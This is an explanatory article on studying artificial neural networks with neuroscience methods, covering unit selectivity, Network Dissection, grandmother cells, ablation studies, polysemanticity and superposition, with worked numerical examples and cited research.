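# Neuroscience-style probing and activation clustering as methods for studying neural networks

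## What can be recorded from a brain and from an artificial network

Neuroscience-style probing is the study of artificial neural networks with techniques first developed for studying brains. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical elements. It gets its abilities from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that the people who build a network specify how it learns but not what it learns. To find out what it has learned, researchers record its elements while it processes an input, try to extract information from the recordings, and switch elements off to see what goes wrong. Activation clustering, a related method, groups inputs that produce similar patterns of internal activity.

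Since at least the 1980s, researchers have borrowed methods from neuroscience to study artificial networks. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Their Nobel-winning work described cells that respond to an edge in one small part of the visual field. Finding the stimulus a cell responds to most strongly has been the standard way to study single neurons ever since. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that an artificial network's "hidden units", the elements between its input and output, can come to encode features a person can interpret. Others in that decade ran cluster analysis on hidden-unit activity. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word.

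### The parts of a small network

The elements of a network are its units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. With incoming numbers x, weights w, bias b and curve σ, the unit's activation is

a = σ(w · x + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5 has activation 1 on the inputs (1, 0.5) and activation 0 on the inputs (0, 1). Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

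Units that process the same input numbers in parallel form a layer. The activations of all the units in a layer on one input make up its activation vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and researchers usually treat all the units that share one set of weights as a single unit, called a channel.

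Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. GPT-2 Small, from 2019, is tiny by present standards and for that reason a favourite object of study. It has 117 million parameters (weights and biases) in 12 successive blocks, according to *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024). The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, a width that *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives in its description of the model. This running vector is the residual stream. Each block first applies attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, one block turns the stream h into h″ as follows:

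h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both parts add to the stream rather than overwrite it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, and that whatever one layer adds persists until another layer cancels it.

Inside the MLP block is an ordinary layer of units:

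MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

In GPT-2 Small, this layer has 3,072 units, called "MLP neurons". This is four times the width of the stream, which is the usual ratio. Each neuron's 768 incoming weights (a row of W₁) determine which inputs activate it, and its 768 outgoing weights (a column of W₂) determine what it adds to the stream. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses this description to study neurons by either their activations or their weights.

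MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates are both units, but the activation function σ acts on each MLP neuron separately, so it makes sense to record a single neuron and ask what it does. Nothing singles out the coordinates of the residual stream in this way. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before.

The complete record of a network's activity on a ten-token sentence is small enough to store on a laptop. The stream after each of the 12 blocks gives 92,160 numbers in total, and the MLP neurons add another 368,640.

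### Techniques and their counterparts

Neuroscientists can record much less from a brain. An electrode picks up the electrical pulses of one neuron or a few. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain, but it measures activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. It takes these measurements in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each of which contains a great many neurons. Most of the pairings below appear in two reviews, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

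| Technique in neuroscience | What the researcher does | Counterpart in an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell recording | Notes which stimuli make one neuron fire | Reading one unit's activation over many inputs |
| fMRI contrast | Finds voxels with a stronger signal for one set of stimuli (faces, say) than for another (objects) | A localizer: finding units with higher activation on one set of inputs than on another |
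| Decoding from activity patterns | Trains a classifier to tell from many voxels or neurons what the subject saw or did | A probe: a small model that predicts a property of the input from an activation vector |
| Lesion or temporary inactivation | Studies behaviour after brain damage, or silences tissue with magnetic pulses or light | Ablation: replacing an activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input |
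| Stimulation | Drives chosen neurons, for example with light, and watches behaviour | Setting activations to a chosen value, or copying them in from another input |
| Comparison of patterns | Checks whether two brain regions treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar | The same calculation on two layers, two networks, or a network and a brain |

Some of these pairs are nearly the same procedure under different names. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls the linear probe essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, the standard decoding method for fMRI, and notes that representational similarity analysis, the usual way to compare patterns, was used on brain data before it was applied to deep networks. The fMRI pairing is looser because a voxel combines the activity of many neurons, while an activation is an exact number, so the logic of the contrast carries over but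 not the measurement. Activation clustering is closest to the last row because it also starts from how similar the activity is for different inputs, but it groups the inputs, while the comparison methods relate one system to another.

### Differences in access

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every unit in an artificial network without noise, on as many inputs as desired (commonly millions), and can return to the same units later if the first recordings missed something. A neuroscientist can record only a limited number of neurons on a limited number of stimuli, and loses access to those neurons when the electrode is removed or the animal dies.

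A second difference is that an artificial network's file contains all of its connections, including how strong each one is and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping which neurons connect to which, and even a complete map would leave out those two properties. An artificial network can also have fewer distinct units to study. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. Convolutional networks reuse their weights across the picture, so Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a well-known image network, which is few enough for people to go through one at a time.

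A researcher can easily silence a unit in an artificial network, force it to a value or rewrite a single weight, and then restore the network by reloading the original file. Human lesion studies depend on injuries that nobody designed, and He and colleagues warn that unobserved factors can influence the outcome even when researchers stimulate the brain deliberately. Any two laboratories can also work on an identical network, so one group can check another's claim about a particular unit. Olah mentions, for example, unit 447 in layer "4c" of InceptionV1, which colleagues all know as a car detector. Barrett and colleagues add that the experimenter can know every stimulus the network has received and the learning rule that set its weights.

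Only people who have the model's weights have this access. Someone limited to a commercial model's public interface sees only inputs and outputs, and is in some respects worse off than a neuroscientist with a scanner.

Access alone has also not produced understanding. AlexNet, the 2012 network that showed how well deep learning could recognise images, has 60 million parameters, all open to inspection, yet six years later Barrett and colleagues wrote that the solutions such networks learn were still not fully understood. Similarly, researchers mapped every neuron and connection of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. Good inference from data is scarce in the study of artificial networks. Although a unit is far simpler than a nerve cell, neuroscience can help with this because it has had to draw conclusions from poor data for a century.

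### Five claims about a part

Saying that part of a network (one unit, a group of units or a whole layer) "represents" or "handles" X can mean several things. It helps to order these meanings by how much they imply about how the network works, from least to most.

1. The part responds to X: its activation is higher, on average, when X is present.
2. X is decodable from the part: given the part's activations alone, a probe can tell whether X is present.
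3. The part is necessary for a task involving X: without it, performance drops.
4. The part is sufficient for the task: it can do the job with the rest silenced.
5. The mechanism is clear: someone can state what the part computes and how, and can predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

To see how these can differ, suppose a road camera has a network that should output "dog" when a dog is in the road. A third of its pictures show a dog, a third a car and a third an empty road. The network has three hidden units, A, B and C. It outputs "dog" whenever A − B is greater than one half, and C has an outgoing weight of zero.

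| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | "dog" |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "no dog" |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "no dog" |

Unit A responds to dogs, with an average activation of 1 on dog pictures and 0.5 on the others. But a probe that uses only A cannot distinguish a dog from a car. Its accuracy is at most two in three, the same as always answering "no dog".

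A probe can decode dogs perfectly from unit C, but nothing downstream uses C, so silencing it changes no output. Real networks contain similar units. *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* (The Transmitter, 2024) describes work by the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and colleagues on an image network in which some units fired only for certain objects. When the team traced the flow of information, they found that those units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify objects.

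Unit A is necessary, because the network misses every dog when A is silenced. It is not sufficient, because with A alone the network also outputs "dog" for every car. Stimulation could mislead an experimenter about this, because forcing A to 1 on an empty road produces the output "dog". A is enough to trigger the answer but not enough to do the task, and people use "sufficient" for both. GPT-2 Small offers a real example of a task too big for one unit. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined how the model completes a span of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. Individual MLP neurons raised or lowered the odds of certain years. None computed "greater than", but the ten most important neurons in one layer, added together, began to approximate it.

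A and B together are sufficient in the road camera. An experimenter could establish that by silencing C and checking every picture, and still not know that the network outputs "dog" for any object without wheels. If a cow wanders into the road, A is 1, B is 0, and the network outputs "dog". The experimenter could not have predicted this error from the earlier tests.

The five claims do not imply one another in sequence. A is necessary although nobody can decode dogs from it alone, and B is necessary although it never responds to a dog. In general, evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a coarser, three-level ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It separates what one can learn by observing, what one can learn by intervening, and what would have happened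 in a particular case had something been different. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations have a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. This does not prove that one has found the mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

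On the ladder of five, responding and decodability need only observation, while necessity and sufficiency require intervention, which involves more choices that can go wrong. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) re-examined several reported parallels between language models and brains under stricter controls. The finding that a map of the world can be decoded from activations held up in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The lesion finding, that damaging different units separately impairs different languages, depended on the model and on the method for picking the units. The decoding result held up partly because the claim it tests is weaker, so this difference is not a reason to prefer decoding.

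## What a single unit responds to

The weakest of the five claims is that a part responds to something, and neuroscientists have the longest experience testing it. An experimenter can turn a bar of light in front of an animal and count a cell's pulses at each angle. The curve relating activity to angle describes the cell's tuning. A cell that fires at only one angle is sharply tuned, or selective. Researchers who study image classifiers usually compare a unit's average activation across classes, because photographs of dogs and buses can't be arranged along a single axis as angles can.

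### Measuring selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that later studies have reused:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that drives it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. For a ReLU unit, whose activation cannot be negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only).

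A unit whose activation averages 8 on dogs and 2 elsewhere has a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. A unit that averages 0.06 on one class and 0 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.06/0.06 = 1.0, the highest possible, though it hardly fires. Selectivity is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the overall size of the response.

The index also depends on the number of classes. Suppose a unit averages 8 on dogs, 8 on cats and 0 on everything else. With ten classes, its index is 0.8. With a thousand, cats barely raise the average of the non-dog classes and the index is 0.998, although the unit's average response to dogs and cats is the same. Conversely, Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. Because the index compares averages, it can be high even when the unit stays at zero for many pictures of its favoured class.

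Another approach is to look at the inputs that activate a unit most. The researcher runs a large dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by the unit's activation and looks for what the top ten or sixty have in common. A variant called activation maximization creates an artificial input by adjusting an image step by step to raise the activation, but the result can be misleading. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) retell the example of a unit that responds to random static. The "optimal" image for it may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the unit in practice.

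Network Dissection replaces the researcher's eye with a score. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a set of images in which people had already marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each object, part, material or colour appears. For each channel of a convolutional network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the channel's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
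2. Enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each of 1,197 concepts, compare that region with the region people labelled, and compute the overlap across the whole dataset.
4. Give the channel the label with the greatest overlap, and count it as a detector if the overlap is above 0.04.

The measure of overlap is "intersection over union":

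IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

The threshold of 0.04 is low. An active region and a labelled region of the same size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues used the score mainly to compare networks, and found that changing the threshold did not change how the networks ranked. But "detector" overstates what a single channel does if it barely passes the threshold. When they asked people to judge labels for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by humans. For the first layer, the raters accepted 37% and 82%.

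The method can only find concepts that are in its dataset, and, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, it attaches just one to each unit. It also ignores all but the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each unit's activations into ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for the best label in each. The labels changed from one range to the next, and some ranges fitted no particular concept. A label based on the top 0.5% of activations may therefore describe only a small part of what a unit does.

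Bau and colleagues found that single units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer are easier to interpret than random mixtures of those units. Earlier work had suggested that the two are equally easy to interpret, which would mean that single units are not special. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 channels, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer holds exactly the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

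### The grandmother cell

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that fires whenever its owner recognises their grandmother, whatever she is wearing, and never fires for anything else. In the strongest version of the idea, it is also the only such cell, so losing it would mean losing the ability to recognise her. These claims need different evidence. Recording from a cell can support the claims that it has no misses and no false alarms, but only for the stimuli the experimenter shows, and it cannot establish that recognition depends on the cell.

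Small networks can learn units that are more active for every word containing a given letter than for any word without it. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes such units in earlier work by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues on networks that modelled short-term memory. The units appeared when the network had to hold several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers argues that widely shared patterns for several words would blend into an ambiguous mixture, while dedicated units keep the words apart.

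The best-known biological case is a cell that responded to the actress Halle Berry, which Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 from recordings with electrodes deep in the human brain. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, this cell in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fired for photographs of Berry, including in costume as Catwoman, and for drawings of her and her printed name, but not for other famous actors. The cell evidently responded to something more abstract than a face, since a photograph and a line of text look almost nothing alike.

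*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) compares the Halle Berry cell to unit 244 in a late layer of one version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. The unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a unit in the older InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. The researchers also looked for a Jennifer Aniston unit in CLIP. They did not find an exact one, but a unit for the television series *Friends* fires for her.

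Both systems contain elements that respond to one subject across very different kinds of image, but neither result establishes a grandmother cell. The Spider-Man unit also responds to ordinary spiders and spider-themed icons, and the *Friends* unit covers more than one person. For the human cell, the difficulty is that an experimenter can show only a limited number of pictures. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things and sees 100 of them. A cell that responds to exactly one has a 1% chance of responding to anything in the session. A cell that responds to twenty has about an 18% chance, and if it does respond, it will usually look just as exclusive, because the session is unlikely to include a second of its twenty. So the method is much more likely to detect cells with several preferred subjects. Quiroga and colleagues were careful on this point and titled a 2008 paper "Sparse but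 not 'grandmother-cell' coding". The recordings also don't show, in either system, what would happen to recognition without the cell or unit.

### From the strongest examples to a meaning

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether one can conclude that a unit encodes what its ten most activating inputs have in common. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through Google's language model BERT and recorded the final-layer vector for a special token that stands for the whole sentence. The units are the 768 coordinates of that vector, not MLP neurons.

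The Quora questions that most strongly activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, while those from novels described a character taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear interpretation and no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a unit, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 coordinates), and some contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

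| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns are real in the sense that random sentences rarely produce them. But random directions produce them at least as often as units do, and each unit had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the activations. BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and share a subject. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of sentences lies furthest out in each. People are also quick to see patterns, and some annotators found them far more often than others did.

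Some directions in BERT have a meaning that holds more widely. In about 2% of the word-unit pairs the team checked, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the unit's activation in all four collections, which should almost never happen by chance. Looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such directions.

This seems to contradict the rotation test in AlexNet, where single units did much better than mixtures. The results may differ because AlexNet's activation function is applied to each channel separately, while nothing singles out the coordinates of BERT's running vector. The studies also used different measures, and a unit passes more easily when human annotators look for any pattern at all than when it must reach a high overlap score.

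Different measures of selectivity can lead to different conclusions about the same unit. Gale and colleagues recorded several thousand units in AlexNet while it processed 721,536 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. One of the most selective units, number 1199 in the layer "fc6", seemed to detect monarch butterflies.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for unit 1199 |
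|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that show a monarch | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | Mean for monarchs compared with the mean for the rest | 0.92 |
| Hit rate | Share of all monarchs that are among those 60 images | 0.05 |
| False alarms | Share of images above the best single threshold that show something else | over 0.99 |

Monarchs appeared in 59 of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most strongly, but 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs did not activate it at all. The threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else also passes a small fraction of the other images. Because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch, these false positives vastly outnumber the monarchs. A unit can therefore have a high mean activation on monarchs, and a top 60 made up almost entirely of them, yet be useless as a monarch detector.

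The measures also disagree on how many units are selective. In the next layer, 1,487 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No hidden unit came close to the grandmother standard. The best one ranked 8% of monarch butterfly images above all images of other classes. Activation maximization gave little support for grandmother units either. Fewer than 5% of the units tested in two hidden layers had artificial images in which at least 80% of viewers saw an object.

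Gale and colleagues also examined three units from other networks that Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors. None reached the precision of 0.75 that an earlier study had required of an object detector, and one had a precision of zero for buses. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Network Dissection measures where in an image a unit is active, while precision measures which whole images activate it most. Still, it shows how imprecise the term "bus detector" is. They think such units respond to some unidentified feature that is more common in pictures of buses or butterflies than elsewhere. That seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than saying that a unit detects buses.

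### From selectivity to importance

A unit can respond to a concept without affecting the network's decision. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to Network Dissection.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend most on their selective units. They trained a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on small pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They computed every unit's selectivity, then set the units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew. If selective units matter most, ranking the units by selectivity and by the increase in error should give similar orders. A rank correlation measures this similarity on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

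The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was near zero for the digits (0.095) and negative for CIFAR-10 (−0.428), where the more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, too, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Depth may explain part of the overall correlation, since selectivity increased with depth while removing units did more damage in early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how a network works, and that such units might even harm the network. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, and that selectivity for simpler features could give different results.

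Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the result but objected to using overall accuracy to measure a unit's importance. They studied a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 of a point, so overall accuracy barely reflects it. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. More selective units tended to have a larger maximum effect on a single class.

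They also removed units cumulatively, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. This difference is partly due to the procedure, which selects units for the damage their removal does. Their comparison with randomly rotated directions is a better control, and removing those directions reduced accuracy on individual classes less than removing actual units did.

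A unit's selectivity is an imperfect guide even to which class will suffer most when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for every class. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, which is far above chance with 365 classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

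These experiments all remove units from a finished network, and there are two reasons why that may not settle the question. Several units may do the same job, so that removing one has little effect although the job is essential. In addition, the network learned its weights with every unit present, so ablation cannot reveal whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore intervened in training. A network normally learns by reducing a number, the loss, that measures its errors. They added a term for the average selectivity of its units:

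loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity)

A negative α adds selectivity to the loss, so training reduces it, while a positive α makes training increase it. Setting α = −1 for an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Stronger suppression reduced accuracy only once mean selectivity had fallen to about a third of its usual level. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

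The penalty applies only to single units, so a network might still have selectivity in mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that the penalty made these less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it made little difference. Image classifiers, at least, can work without much of the class selectivity they ordinarily learn.

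To study why networks learn class selectivity, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It fell within a few more passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Strongly suppressing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training clearly reduced the network's accuracy. Starting the same suppression after one to five passes had almost no effect.

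This narrows the earlier conclusion but does not overturn it, because the harm appeared only under strong suppression. At α = −1, the strength that had worked best for Leavitt and Morcos, Ranadive and colleagues saw little difference no matter when they began suppression. They propose that an untrained network behaves almost like a single layer. They speculate that all its layers therefore learn the same crude shortcuts to the classes at first, and they explain the selective units that remain in the early and middle layers as left over from that phase. In the finished network, removing selective units from those layers did less damage than removing units at random, but in the last group of layers it did more, so selective units in the middle of the network and next to the output should not be expected to be equally important.

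There is less evidence from language models, and it is mixed. Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a network trained only to predict text had a unit that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which removing this "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. They also cite a study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing other units.

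Much of the dispute comes from hypotheses too vague to be falsified. In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos start with one such hypothesis, that selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function, and make it more specific in stages. In the final version, removing a unit selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the loss should be larger the more selective the unit is. A rival hypothesis is that the network represents curves by a combination of many units, in which case removing that combination should do more damage than removing any one of them. The random rotations of Zhou and colleagues do not test this, because a combination chosen at random is unlikely to be the one that represents curves.

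## Whether the single unit is the right thing to study

A network might represent curves by a combination of units, which recordings from one unit would miss. This is one case of a general objection to studying units one at a time, which most researchers had accepted by 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, describes the current consensus as being that interpreting a model means moving beyond the neuron as the unit of analysis. An essay from the same month reopened the question for the MLP neurons of language models, and it had drawn both support and criticism by the end of November.

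### The case against single units

The objection has four premises:

1. A network represents features as directions in activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network uses, and its direction is a particular mixture of units.
2. Nothing forces these directions to line up with single units.
3. A network has more features to represent than it has units, so they can't each have a unit of their own.
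4. Many units do in fact respond to several unrelated things.

Anyone who accepts all four should look for the directions and expect little from single units.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a 50-layer image classifier, whose neuron 1929 was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. Such units are easy to find, but recording their activity does not reveal why they respond this way. The network may store its features in directions that don't line up with individual units, or it may have too few units for its features.

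To see how the angle alone can do it, suppose a layer has to carry two numbers, x for the amount of lipstick in a picture and y for the amount of wild boar. It could give each number its own unit. It could equally well set its two units to

u₁ = (x + y)/√2

u₂ = (x − y)/√2

A picture of lipstick alone (x = 1, y = 0) gives activations of 0.71 and 0.71. A picture of a boar alone gives 0.71 and −0.71. Both units respond to both subjects, and the first can't tell them apart. Yet the layer has lost nothing, because a linear readout recovers each number exactly:

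(u₁ + u₂)/√2 = x

(u₁ − u₂)/√2 = y

The next layer can compute these sums with its ordinary weights, and so can a probe. The arrangement rotates the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. Two features share two units, so there are enough units for both. For this reason *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves "superposition" for layers that linearly represent more features than they have dimensions.

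The turn loses no information only as long as no step treats the units separately. Suppose each unit now passes through ReLU, so that the boar picture gives 0.71 and 0. A picture with half the amount of each subject (x = y = 0.5) also gives 0.71 and 0, so no readout can tell the two pictures apart. If x and y had their own units, both would pass through ReLU unchanged, since neither is ever negative. Training can therefore favor some arrangements of the units over others.

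MLP neurons are arguably natural units because the activation function acts on each of them separately. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) formalize this argument in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* to explain why any neurons are interpretable at all. The argument mostly doesn't apply to residual-stream coordinates, although the training algorithm adjusts each weight separately, which can make a few coordinates unusual. Even for MLP neurons, the argument implies only that the choice of axes affects the network's computation, not that each axis has a single meaning. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* says only that activation functions "somewhat" concentrate meaning in single neurons.

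### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Even if a network favours its own axes, it may have too few of them. This is the starting point of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The hypothesis is that a network copes with the shortage by giving features overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sums up the conditions in one line, where ≪ means "is much smaller than":

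active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features

If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. Sharing is affordable because only a few features are active at once.

Two units can represent three features, A, B and C, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. To read a feature, we multiply the two activations by the two numbers in its direction, add the products, and replace a negative result with zero (ReLU). When A alone is active, the units' activations are (1, 0). The readout is then exactly right, because the sum is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, which ReLU turns into 0. When A and B are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readout gives 0.5 for each instead of 1, an error researchers call interference. If A and B each appear in 1% of inputs, independently of each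 other, they coincide in one input in 10,000, so a network may perform better with this occasional error than with a feature left out.

Networks trained on small artificial problems learn to use superposition, so it "definitely occurs in at least some situations", as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) puts it. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because a layer with enough dimensions for all its features would also have them if those features didn't line up with individual neurons.

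Neuroscientists had already found cells that respond to several things, a property they call mixed selectivity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects. The recordings came from the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and working memory. Many cells responded to combinations, such as a particular object in a particular kind of memory test. A decoder could recover each aspect of the task from the cells' combined activity, even after the researchers had removed individual cells' selectivity for that aspect.

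Rigotti and colleagues argued that the mixing is useful. Suppose an animal should press a lever when exactly one of two conditions, a and b, holds, where each is 0 or 1. A downstream cell that compares a weighted sum of a and b with a threshold can't get all four cases right. Now add a cell that fires only when both conditions hold, so that its activity is the product ab. The sum

a + b − 2ab

is 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise. The added cell has to combine the conditions nonlinearly. A cell that simply added them, like u₁ in the lipstick example, would give the downstream cell nothing new. In the recordings, varied nonlinear mixtures spread the activity over many dimensions, and the number of dimensions fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

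Mixed selectivity and superposition both produce units that are hard to interpret one at a time, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the prefrontal cortex, a few task variables are spread over many cells, and the cells' responses to combinations of these variables make new decisions possible. In superposition, many features share a few units, so features that are active together interfere with each other, which the network can tolerate only when it is rare. Adding units should reduce superposition, but mixed selectivity would remain useful even in a brain with cells to spare.

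Klindt and colleagues do not distinguish the terms and use "mixed selectivity" for any neuron that represents several unrelated features. They looked for superposition in both networks and brains, scoring each direction in activation space by how similar its five most activating images were. In an early layer of a 50-layer image classifier, directions that they found by clustering activation vectors scored higher than single neurons, and the pattern largely held in three sets of recordings of visual responses in the brain. These results are consistent with superposition but do not establish it, because clustering picks directions that point towards groups of similar activation vectors. The top images for those directions will tend to look alike whether or not the network uses the directions.

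### How the field left neurons behind

Two projects in 2023 did much to turn researchers away from single neurons in language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small one-layer model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The other project, at OpenAI, had a language model write explanations of neurons and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

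*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, from the same year, was less discouraging about studying single neurons. It searched for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers seemed to represent many features in superposition, through combinations of a few neurons. In middle layers, some neurons each appeared dedicated to a single, more abstract feature of the context.

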